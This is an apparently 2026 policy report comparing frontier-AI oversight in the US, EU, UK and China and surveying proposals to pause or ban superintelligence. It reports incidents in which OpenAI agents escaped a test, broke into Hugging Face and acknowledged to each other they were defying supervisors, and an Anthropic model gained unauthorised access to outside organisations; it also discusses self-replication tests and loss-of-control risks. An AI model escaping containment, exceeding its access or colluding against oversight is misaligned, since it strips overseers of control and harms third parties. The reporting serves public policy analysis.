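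War on the Rocks sees the episode as a failure of the voluntary approach, although the framework did not exist yet and the agencies had until the start of August to write it. But Anthropic says it had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and others, and officials still forced the model offline three days after its release. Other developers therefore had good reason to doubt that voluntary testing would protect them.

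### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI launched next. It had spent about a month showing GPT-5.6 to the government, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to stagger the release but, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the 26 June launch to about 20 partners.

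OpenAI said it had accepted these limits at the government's request. The company described its case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, but said that such a process should not become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026). By 8 July the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

| | Order of 2 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary framework | Export-control directive | Government request |
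| When officials step in | Before release to trusted partners | Three days after release | Before launch |
| Restriction | Up to 30 days of government access | No access for foreign nationals, so Anthropic cut off everyone | About 20 approved partners at first |
| How it ends | The developer releases the model to partners | The Commerce Department lifts the controls, with conditions | The administration clears a broad launch |

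The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline but kept it secret. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that officials would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

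Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and soon received 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest blacked out. He learned little except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy reached an agreement with the government in September over further documents, but in November the White House's cyber office declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

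There are sensible reasons to hide part of the framework. A published hacking benchmark could help a developer train a model to stay just below the threshold, and the test questions might help attackers. These reasons don't explain why the government will not say who may read the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that outsiders do not know which models it covers, or whether a participating developer may still share a model with other governments. Such sharing matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests American models before release.

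### Whether the review is a licence in practice

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, makes the fullest case that the government now licenses frontier models. He concedes that no single step amounts to a licence, but argues that the administration has set a standard, chosen who gets a model early, decided when the public may have it, and shown that it can take a model away. OpenAI agreed to limits on its model two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so it is hard to call its consent free.

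The Center for American Progress is on the left, but some people on the right agree with Conner. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion by 26 June. It says that nobody knows what a company must do to get approval, and that even the administration does not seem to know which safety standards it would accept.

Reddy thinks the scheme would have drifted this way even without the threat of export controls. Companies want a say in who the trusted partners are, and they have to approach the government to learn whether their models are covered. A company could refuse to take part and bet that officials would do nothing, but Reddy considers that unlikely after what happened to Anthropic.

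Defenders of the administration can point to the order's wording and, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), to the White House's public statement that it was not conducting oversight of AI models. A Just Security article says the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system by this order, because it invokes no statute that would allow one. The article predicts that courts would quickly stop agencies that tried to impose permits without such a statute.

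This reply is right about the law, but in June Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated. A developer whose main product is offline loses customers every day, so it has a strong reason to negotiate instead of waiting for a judge. Another company, Legion Legaltech, went to court over the directive on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

For about a month in the summer of 2026, the US government in practice licensed the most capable American models. It is unclear whether it still does, because the framework that has applied since August is secret. Companies have released new models since then, but this is weak evidence that licensing has ended, because the public record would look the same if the government were approving every application.

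The arrangement also lacks most of what makes a licensing system useful. Drug companies know roughly what evidence regulators want, how long they may take and where to appeal, but AI developers have no published standard and no clear route of appeal. Conner worries that officials could show favouritism, for example by giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or by holding back a company that competes with one in which the president's family has invested. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but suspicion of the government's motives was predictable, because the defence department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls.

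Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers described Washington's power over the models as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. According to War on the Rocks, unpredictable interruptions could push developers and governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as capable. That would undermine the lead that Trump said he was protecting when he cancelled the May signing.

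Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a procedure if the government is going to block and unblock models. Until Congress does, Chinese developers have a clearer idea than American ones of what their government tests before release, because China publishes its standard.

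### Trump's answer to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Trump rejected calls for a slowdown from many scientists and some company heads. This was consistent with his remarks to reporters in May about the lead over China. Marcus pointed out that Trump was denouncing AI regulation on Truth Social while his own officials used a secret framework to judge which models companies could release.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than Marcus suggests. The review covers only a model's release, so a company waiting for approval can keep using the model internally and train the next one. Trump can therefore hold back a product for a month without slowing research. For the same reason, the review would do little about AI that improves itself inside a laboratory, and China's registration rules have the same gap. The directive to Anthropic was an exception because it also barred the company's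 foreign staff from the models.

On 29 September, Trump ordered agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" and agreed on safety standards with the heads of AI companies. The agreement is not legally binding, but the companies have a practical reason to follow it because the Commerce Department has already shown what it might do if they don't.

The administration also has a "Super Intelligence" task force, whose members are divided. Trump's circle has disagreed about AI before, and the sides sometimes shift. Sacks reportedly objected in May that the draft order went too far, but in June he publicly defended a much harsher measure against Anthropic.

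### State laws and federal attempts to override them

States have gone further than the federal government in making AI safety a legal duty. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires the largest developers to report serious incidents and publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. New York has passed a similar law. Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, sought to replace such state rules with a single national policy and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the department has joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The administration needs the courts or Congress to override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium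 on state AI regulation. A narrower bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would temporarily suspend certain state laws while creating a federal framework.

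## Rules for the most capable models in the EU and UK

The European Union already has a law close to the one that Anthropic and Rozenshtein want from Congress. The AI Act states publicly which models the rules cover and what their developers must do, and it lets the regulator take a model off the market. Britain promised a narrower law in 2024 but has relied on a government institute that tests models with their developers' consent.

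### Which models the AI Act covers

Most of the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, deals with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces that chapter through its AI Office. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider, usually the developer, must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

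Providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" have heavier duties. These are models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP qualifies, a tenth of the main threshold in Biden's revoked order. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts.

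For a large language model that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the European Commission (2025) accepts a standard estimate in its guidelines:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and four to calculate how the parameter should change. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. The Commission allows a 30 percent margin of error, but 30 percent less is about 2.5 × 10²⁵, which is still above it.

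Developers can instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, 16,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed, would reach 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 65 days.

The estimate depends heavily on a model's design. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token. If the model in the example used a tenth of its parameters per token, the estimate would fall to about 3.6 × 10²⁴, below the threshold.

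Whether a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP also depends on which computing counts. The guidelines include computing used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards. They exclude safety evaluations and the training of a larger parent model that the developer distils into a smaller one. A distilled model can inherit much of its parent's ability, so a very capable model could stay under the threshold. The Commission could still designate such a model if officials noticed it.

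*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, defends training compute as the best measure available before deployment, partly because outsiders can potentially check it. But it warns that training compute tracks ability less well than it used to. One reason is that models now improve their answers by reasoning for longer when someone uses them, which training compute does not include. The study suggests using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would mean raising it regularly. The Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says the threshold is under review.

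### What providers must do

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the duty can begin before training ends. The provider may argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies, and the Commission accepts or rejects that argument.

The provider must also test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce any systemic risks. It must protect the model and the computers it runs on, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Under the guidelines, these incidents include a model copying its own parameters to another system. Open-weight models with systemic risk are not exempt from these duties.

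Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which turns these duties into procedures. A company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Other companies have to persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter adopt a written framework for managing systemic risks. They must always assess four risks, which CSET lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. If a risk is too high, the company must reduce it and assess it again until it is acceptable. According to the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), this will often require at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

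Signatories must consider how loss of control might happen, for instance because a model deceives people, copies itself or resists having its goals changed. Neither the American review nor China's compulsory assessment includes this.

A weakness of the Code is that each company defines its own acceptable level of risk and does most of the testing. In November, three civil society groups and several researchers, including Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that they want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results for itself.

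The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer is on the list. Whether or not they signed, all of these companies must obey the Act if they offer a covered model in the EU.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and order providers to change or recall them. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to €15 million if that turnover is below €500 million.

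The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

The Commission faced a harder case after two incidents during testing in the summer. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was time for the companies to "get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that Regnier also raised the possibility of recalling models, which the Commission had not publicly mentioned before in connection with particular incidents.

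The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Officials asked, among other things, whether the companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. By November the Commission was also asking how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says it has so far only requested information and is assessing the replies.

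If the Commission does open a case, the companies have a serious defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers think the Act therefore doesn't apply. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act gives that argument some support, because it requires providers to address systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. If the Commission wins, the EU will have partly closed the gap that China and the United States leave open for dangerous work inside a laboratory. If it loses, the Act will offer much less protection against the kind of incident that the Code describes as loss of control.

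The AI Office may also be short of staff. In July it had 145 people, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Chloé Touzet, of the campaign group SaferAI, wants the office to focus on the few companies that develop the most capable models.

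The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The package also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content. Before it passed, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The main leniency for those models was in the original Act, which gives providers until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

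### What the EU says about AGI

The AI Act does not mention AGI, ban its development or set special conditions for it. The models it calls "general-purpose" include chatbots well below human ability.

The European Commission's policy papers are more favourable to AGI. Its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) expects the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", which it describes as matching human capabilities on complex and diverse tasks. It later discusses how to finance further progress towards AGI. The plan is not binding, but it endorses AGI more plainly than China's Five-Year Plan does, because it uses the English term and defines it by comparison with human capabilities. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in 2025 that she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. *A Br(AI)ghter Future for the EU?* (2026),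 from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), concludes that the EU is striving for AGI and largely copying the American model.

The EU's plans for frontier AI start with computing power. The Commission wants up to five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips, compared with up to 25,000 in the EU's best existing AI supercomputers. It hopes to raise €20 billion for them within a wider goal of €200 billion for AI. Much of both sums would be private money. The EU also has a pilot scheme called RAISE, which pools computing, data, money and researchers for science. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy* links it to the idea of a "CERN of AI", after Europe's shared particle physics laboratory.

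The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) reports the views of more than 100 experts who advised the office that year. They found that frontier AI development was concentrated largely outside the EU, that Europe lacked enough computing power and growth capital, and that it had one to two years to improve its position. *The Geopolitics of AGI*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, adds that the EU's programmes are under-resourced and scattered across institutions. The American companies' planned spending for 2026 alone is several times the EU's target of €200 billion, and some of the EU money may never arrive. The EU therefore shares the American and Chinese ambition to build advanced AI, but has done much less to achieve it.

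### The UK's institute and its missing bill

Britain created the AI Safety Institute within the government's technology department in November 2023, around the time of its Bletchley Park summit. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on serious risks with security implications, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. The United States renamed its own institute four months later, for similar reasons.

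The institute tests whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It also studies how easily users can get around a model's safeguards. To assess the risk of losing control of AI, its researchers test models separately on the tasks an AI would have to complete to replicate itself, such as obtaining computing power and copying files to it. In December 2025 the institute reported that the success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 percent to 60 percent in two years. These tests are controlled, so a high score does not mean that a model could spread across the internet unnoticed. The institute also reported that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

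Ministers set up the institute without legal powers to demand a model, delay its release or fine its developer, so it needs companies' permission to test models before release. It has gained access to leading American models this way, and it can test open-weight models such as Kimi K3 without permission. But a company could stop cooperating at any time, and it might have the strongest reason to do so when its model was most worrying.

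In its 2024 manifesto, the UK Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its legislative plans, the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate. In 2025 ministers considered a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which delayed the legislation, and they had not introduced a bill by the end of that year.

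Some UK parliamentarians want to ban superintelligence, but the government has focused on research into controlling it. In July 2025 its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, with £15 million from governments, companies and charities for work on keeping advanced AI systems safe and under human control. The project does not limit what companies may build.

### Four systems compared

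The table compares the main arrangement for reviewing advanced models in each system.

| | EU | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Providers of systemic-risk models on the EU market | Developers that agree to tests | Developers that join the federal review | Providers of AI services to the public |
| When | From notification, then throughout the model's life | Often before release | Before release to trusted partners | Before release, then monitoring |
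| Trigger | 10²⁵ FLOP or designation | An agreement with the institute | A secret hacking benchmark | A public service that could influence opinion |
| Penalty | Fines, restrictions or recall | None | None in the order | Regulators can order corrections or suspend the service |

The American column omits export controls and California's law. The June order has no penalties, but the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, so a company that relied on the order's wording would underestimate its risk. California's law imposes duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the heaviest apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The state can fine these larger developers up to $1 million per violation, far less than 3 percent of their revenue.

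China is the strictest of the four about permission to launch a model, whereas a provider in the EU can release one without waiting for the Commission's approval. The EU is stricter than China about the dangers a company must look for, and it can impose much larger fines. The EU's trigger is public and easy to apply, but it is a poorer guide to danger than the American one, which at least measures something a model can do.

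### Whether the rules reach the companies that matter

One objection to the European rules is that the industry they regulate may be based elsewhere, in places such as California and Hangzhou.

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Offering the model there as a download or through paid online access counts. The leading American developers signed the Code voluntarily, presumably because they want European customers.

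DeepSeek's December policy suggests that the Code may also have influence in China. DeepSeek has not signed the Code, but its policy uses the EU's term "systemic risk", covers almost the same four dangers and defines loss of control in nearly the same words. These similarities are hard to explain as coincidence, though DeepSeek might have borrowed the wording without intending to accept the EU's authority.

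The reply is weaker for open-weight models. The Commission can fine a Chinese developer and tell it to withdraw a model, but people who have already downloaded the weights can keep using them. Collecting a fine from a company with no European office could also be hard.

American companies are easier to fine, but President Trump objects to such fines. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". It is also harder for the EU to threaten a ban than its market size suggests, because European businesses depend on the models it would be banning. The experts who advised the AI Office considered weaker models an imperfect substitute, so recalling a frontier model would hurt its European users as well as its developer.

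## Western proposals to slow or ban superintelligence

No Western government has a law against building superintelligence, although the European Commission can recall a model after a company has built it. Scientists, legislators and, since September 2026, the heads of several AI companies have proposed ways to slow or stop work on superintelligence. These proposals differ a good deal, although people tend to call any of them a "pause". A timed pause ends after a set period. A conditional ban lasts until a set condition is met, such as scientists agreeing that the work is safe. In a coordinated slowdown, rival developers reduce their pace together. Narrower proposals restrict one activity, usually the use of AI to build better AI.

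### Open letters from 2023 to 2025

The best-known call for a timed pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules with independent experts. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and, from China, Zeng Yi. No leading laboratory stopped, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

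In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for any work to stop, which probably explains why Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could sign it. Zeng signed again, as did Zhang Yaqin, the former president of Baidu. Although it offered politicians no policy to adopt, the statement probably made it easier for them to talk about extinction.

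The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories include Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon, and, from China, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin. The heads of the leading American laboratories did not sign. Tens of thousands of people had signed by late 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with a similar aim. The statement does not specify how to test whether either condition has been met, or who would decide how many scientists can dissent before there is no longer a consensus.

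American legislators have started to cite these texts. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill that would halt construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Its findings mention both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement. The bill is also a conditional ban, but it applies to data centers, which inspectors can find more easily than training runs.

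### The slowdown calls of September 2026

Demands for restraint grew after the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), they referred to the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

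Five days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large collection of text. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that some people in the industry believe AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

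Several colleagues backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger's reply is better evidence than the size of Coxon's audience, because Hubinger works on the problem at Anthropic and had a job there to lose.

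More than 1,000 researchers signed a separate statement that month, and on 12 September Amodei published a long essay. He warned that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he wanted developers to stop competing for technical supremacy, accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. Because he thought voluntary action by one company would not be enough, he asked democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and called for negotiations with "authoritarian powers" such as China.

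Amodei proposed slowing down together with his rivals rather than before them. He said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the resignation, describes Amodei's essay as a plan to keep building. The proposal could be both a slowdown and a plan to keep building, since a company can slow development without stopping it.

AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that his rivals Altman and Musk publicly agreed with him. Hassabis also supported the call, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, indicated agreement. Garekar and AsiaOne report that these men agreed in principle, but not that any of them set a date, accepted a limit on computing power or cancelled a training run. Before the essay, OpenAI and Anthropic had taken smaller but more concrete steps. Both had paused some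 evaluations while they added monitoring, and Anthropic had promised to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

Trump called the warnings a hoax. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" and one big meeting with the industry. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted action to slow development, but neither he nor Johnson proposed a specific measure. By 23 September, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act, according to the headline of Barrett (2026), *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

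There was little sign of a slowdown by early November. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Amodei wanted to slow this progress, but much of it may date from before his essay, so the estimate does not show that he broke his word.

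### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI, and create a federal department to regulate AI after the pause.

The bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar had set a lower bar in their announcement summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that matches people across such a range is roughly what most people mean by AGI,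 so the earlier version would have banned AGI too. The version they introduced is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence, but a court would still have to decide what counts as "most" tasks and which humans to compare the system with.

The bill also bans systems well short of superintelligence if they have a "precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the ability to:

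- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions and hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive people
- modify its own functions

The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits. Deployment includes use inside the company that built the system. This is the bill's broadest provision, and it would apply inside laboratories, where Chinese registration and the American review both leave a gap.

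The pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the same threshold that triggers the EU's duties on systemic risk. It would begin at once and last, with no fixed end date, until the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Its length would therefore depend on how fast Congress funds the department and the president fills its posts. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts vacant, though such a president would be unlikely to have signed the bill.

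After the pause, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the Department of Artificial Intelligence. They would have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department, advised by an expert board, would monitor frontier systems throughout their life. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

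Individuals who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders's Senate office compares to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so an engineer who ignored an obvious risk might break the law without intending to build a banned system.

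The department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. The sponsors' summary also lists export controls and coordination with allies. The domestic restrictions would not depend on other countries' agreement.

The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Republicans control Congress, whose members have struggled to agree on much milder AI rules, as the Associated Press notes in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Some of its supporters work in the AI industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself,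 thinks the present course will most likely lead to "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

Some people who share the sponsors' worries won't support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus also wants a federal AI agency and could accept a pause of several years, but he opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and unilateral (Marcus 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

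### Narrower bills, a lawsuit and a British proposal

Casar has since proposed a smaller plan. In early November he posted "Ban RSI". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In an interview released on 11 November, he called a "skinny bill" on RSI an important priority for the new Congress and said he hoped some Republicans might support it. The plan would leave out the new department and the general pause. It still lacks detail. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

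California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, describe two mechanisms that would begin in April 2027. Both would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

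Under the first mechanism, a developer could use only a certain percentage of its computing power for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The rest could go to other uses, such as serving customers. Because the cap is a percentage, a company that doubled its data centres could also double its research, so the cap would slow a fast-growing company less than it first appears.

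The second mechanism is a waiting period. For a set time after last changing a model's weights, a developer could train the model further, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to automate frontier research. Its researchers would have to use an older model for that. This directly targets the feedback loop in self-improvement by delaying when each new model can help build the next. To enforce the rule, a regulator would need to see how the developer uses the model internally, since the same model on the same chips could be answering customers or designing its successor.

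On 12 November, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, which help to show that the defendants knew of a danger. The plaintiffs still have to persuade a judge that building a risky product can be an unfair business practice before it has caused the harm they fear, and that a court should settle the question when Congress has not.

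In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and beyond. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk, drafted the bill. The government has not adopted it, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time.

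| Kind of proposal | Example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timed pause | Open letter of March 2023 | No leading laboratory paused |
| Conditional ban | *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) | No Western government has adopted it |
| Coordinated slowdown | Amodei's essay | Agreement in principle from rivals |
| Permanent ban with a pause | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in Congress |
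| Limit on one activity | Casar's "skinny bill" | Announced as a priority |
| Limit on one activity | California's SB 27 | Introduced in the state legislature |

### Whether the arguments hold up

Supporters of a pause mainly argue that developers are learning to make AI more capable faster than they are learning to control it. Hubinger's remark and the summer's escapes both support this. The 2025 treaty proposal adds that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 percent. Opponents reply that delay also does harm. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), a Washington think tank, says a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research and lower prices for families. If the danger is anywhere near 10 percent, this reply is weak against a short pause, because a delayed medicine eventually arrives and extinction is permanent.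 It is stronger against a permanent ban, which would give up the benefits for good even if researchers later found a reliable method of control.

A pause makes people safer only if researchers use the time well, and for that they need capable models to study. As Reason describes it, the Sanders and Casar bill would make it illegal merely to possess a model that deceives people, but researchers who study deception need such models. The sponsors could fix this with an exemption for approved safety research. SB 27 avoids the problem by allowing safety work on a new model during the waiting period.

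Reason also objects, correctly, that the bill's text would ban AI systems that people already use. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, and both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI. Smaller or more specialised systems would probably fall outside the ban, but the leading models would not. For people who think those models are already too dangerous, banning them is the purpose of the bill. For anyone who supported the bill believing, as its title suggests, that it concerned only a future superintelligence, this is a serious flaw.

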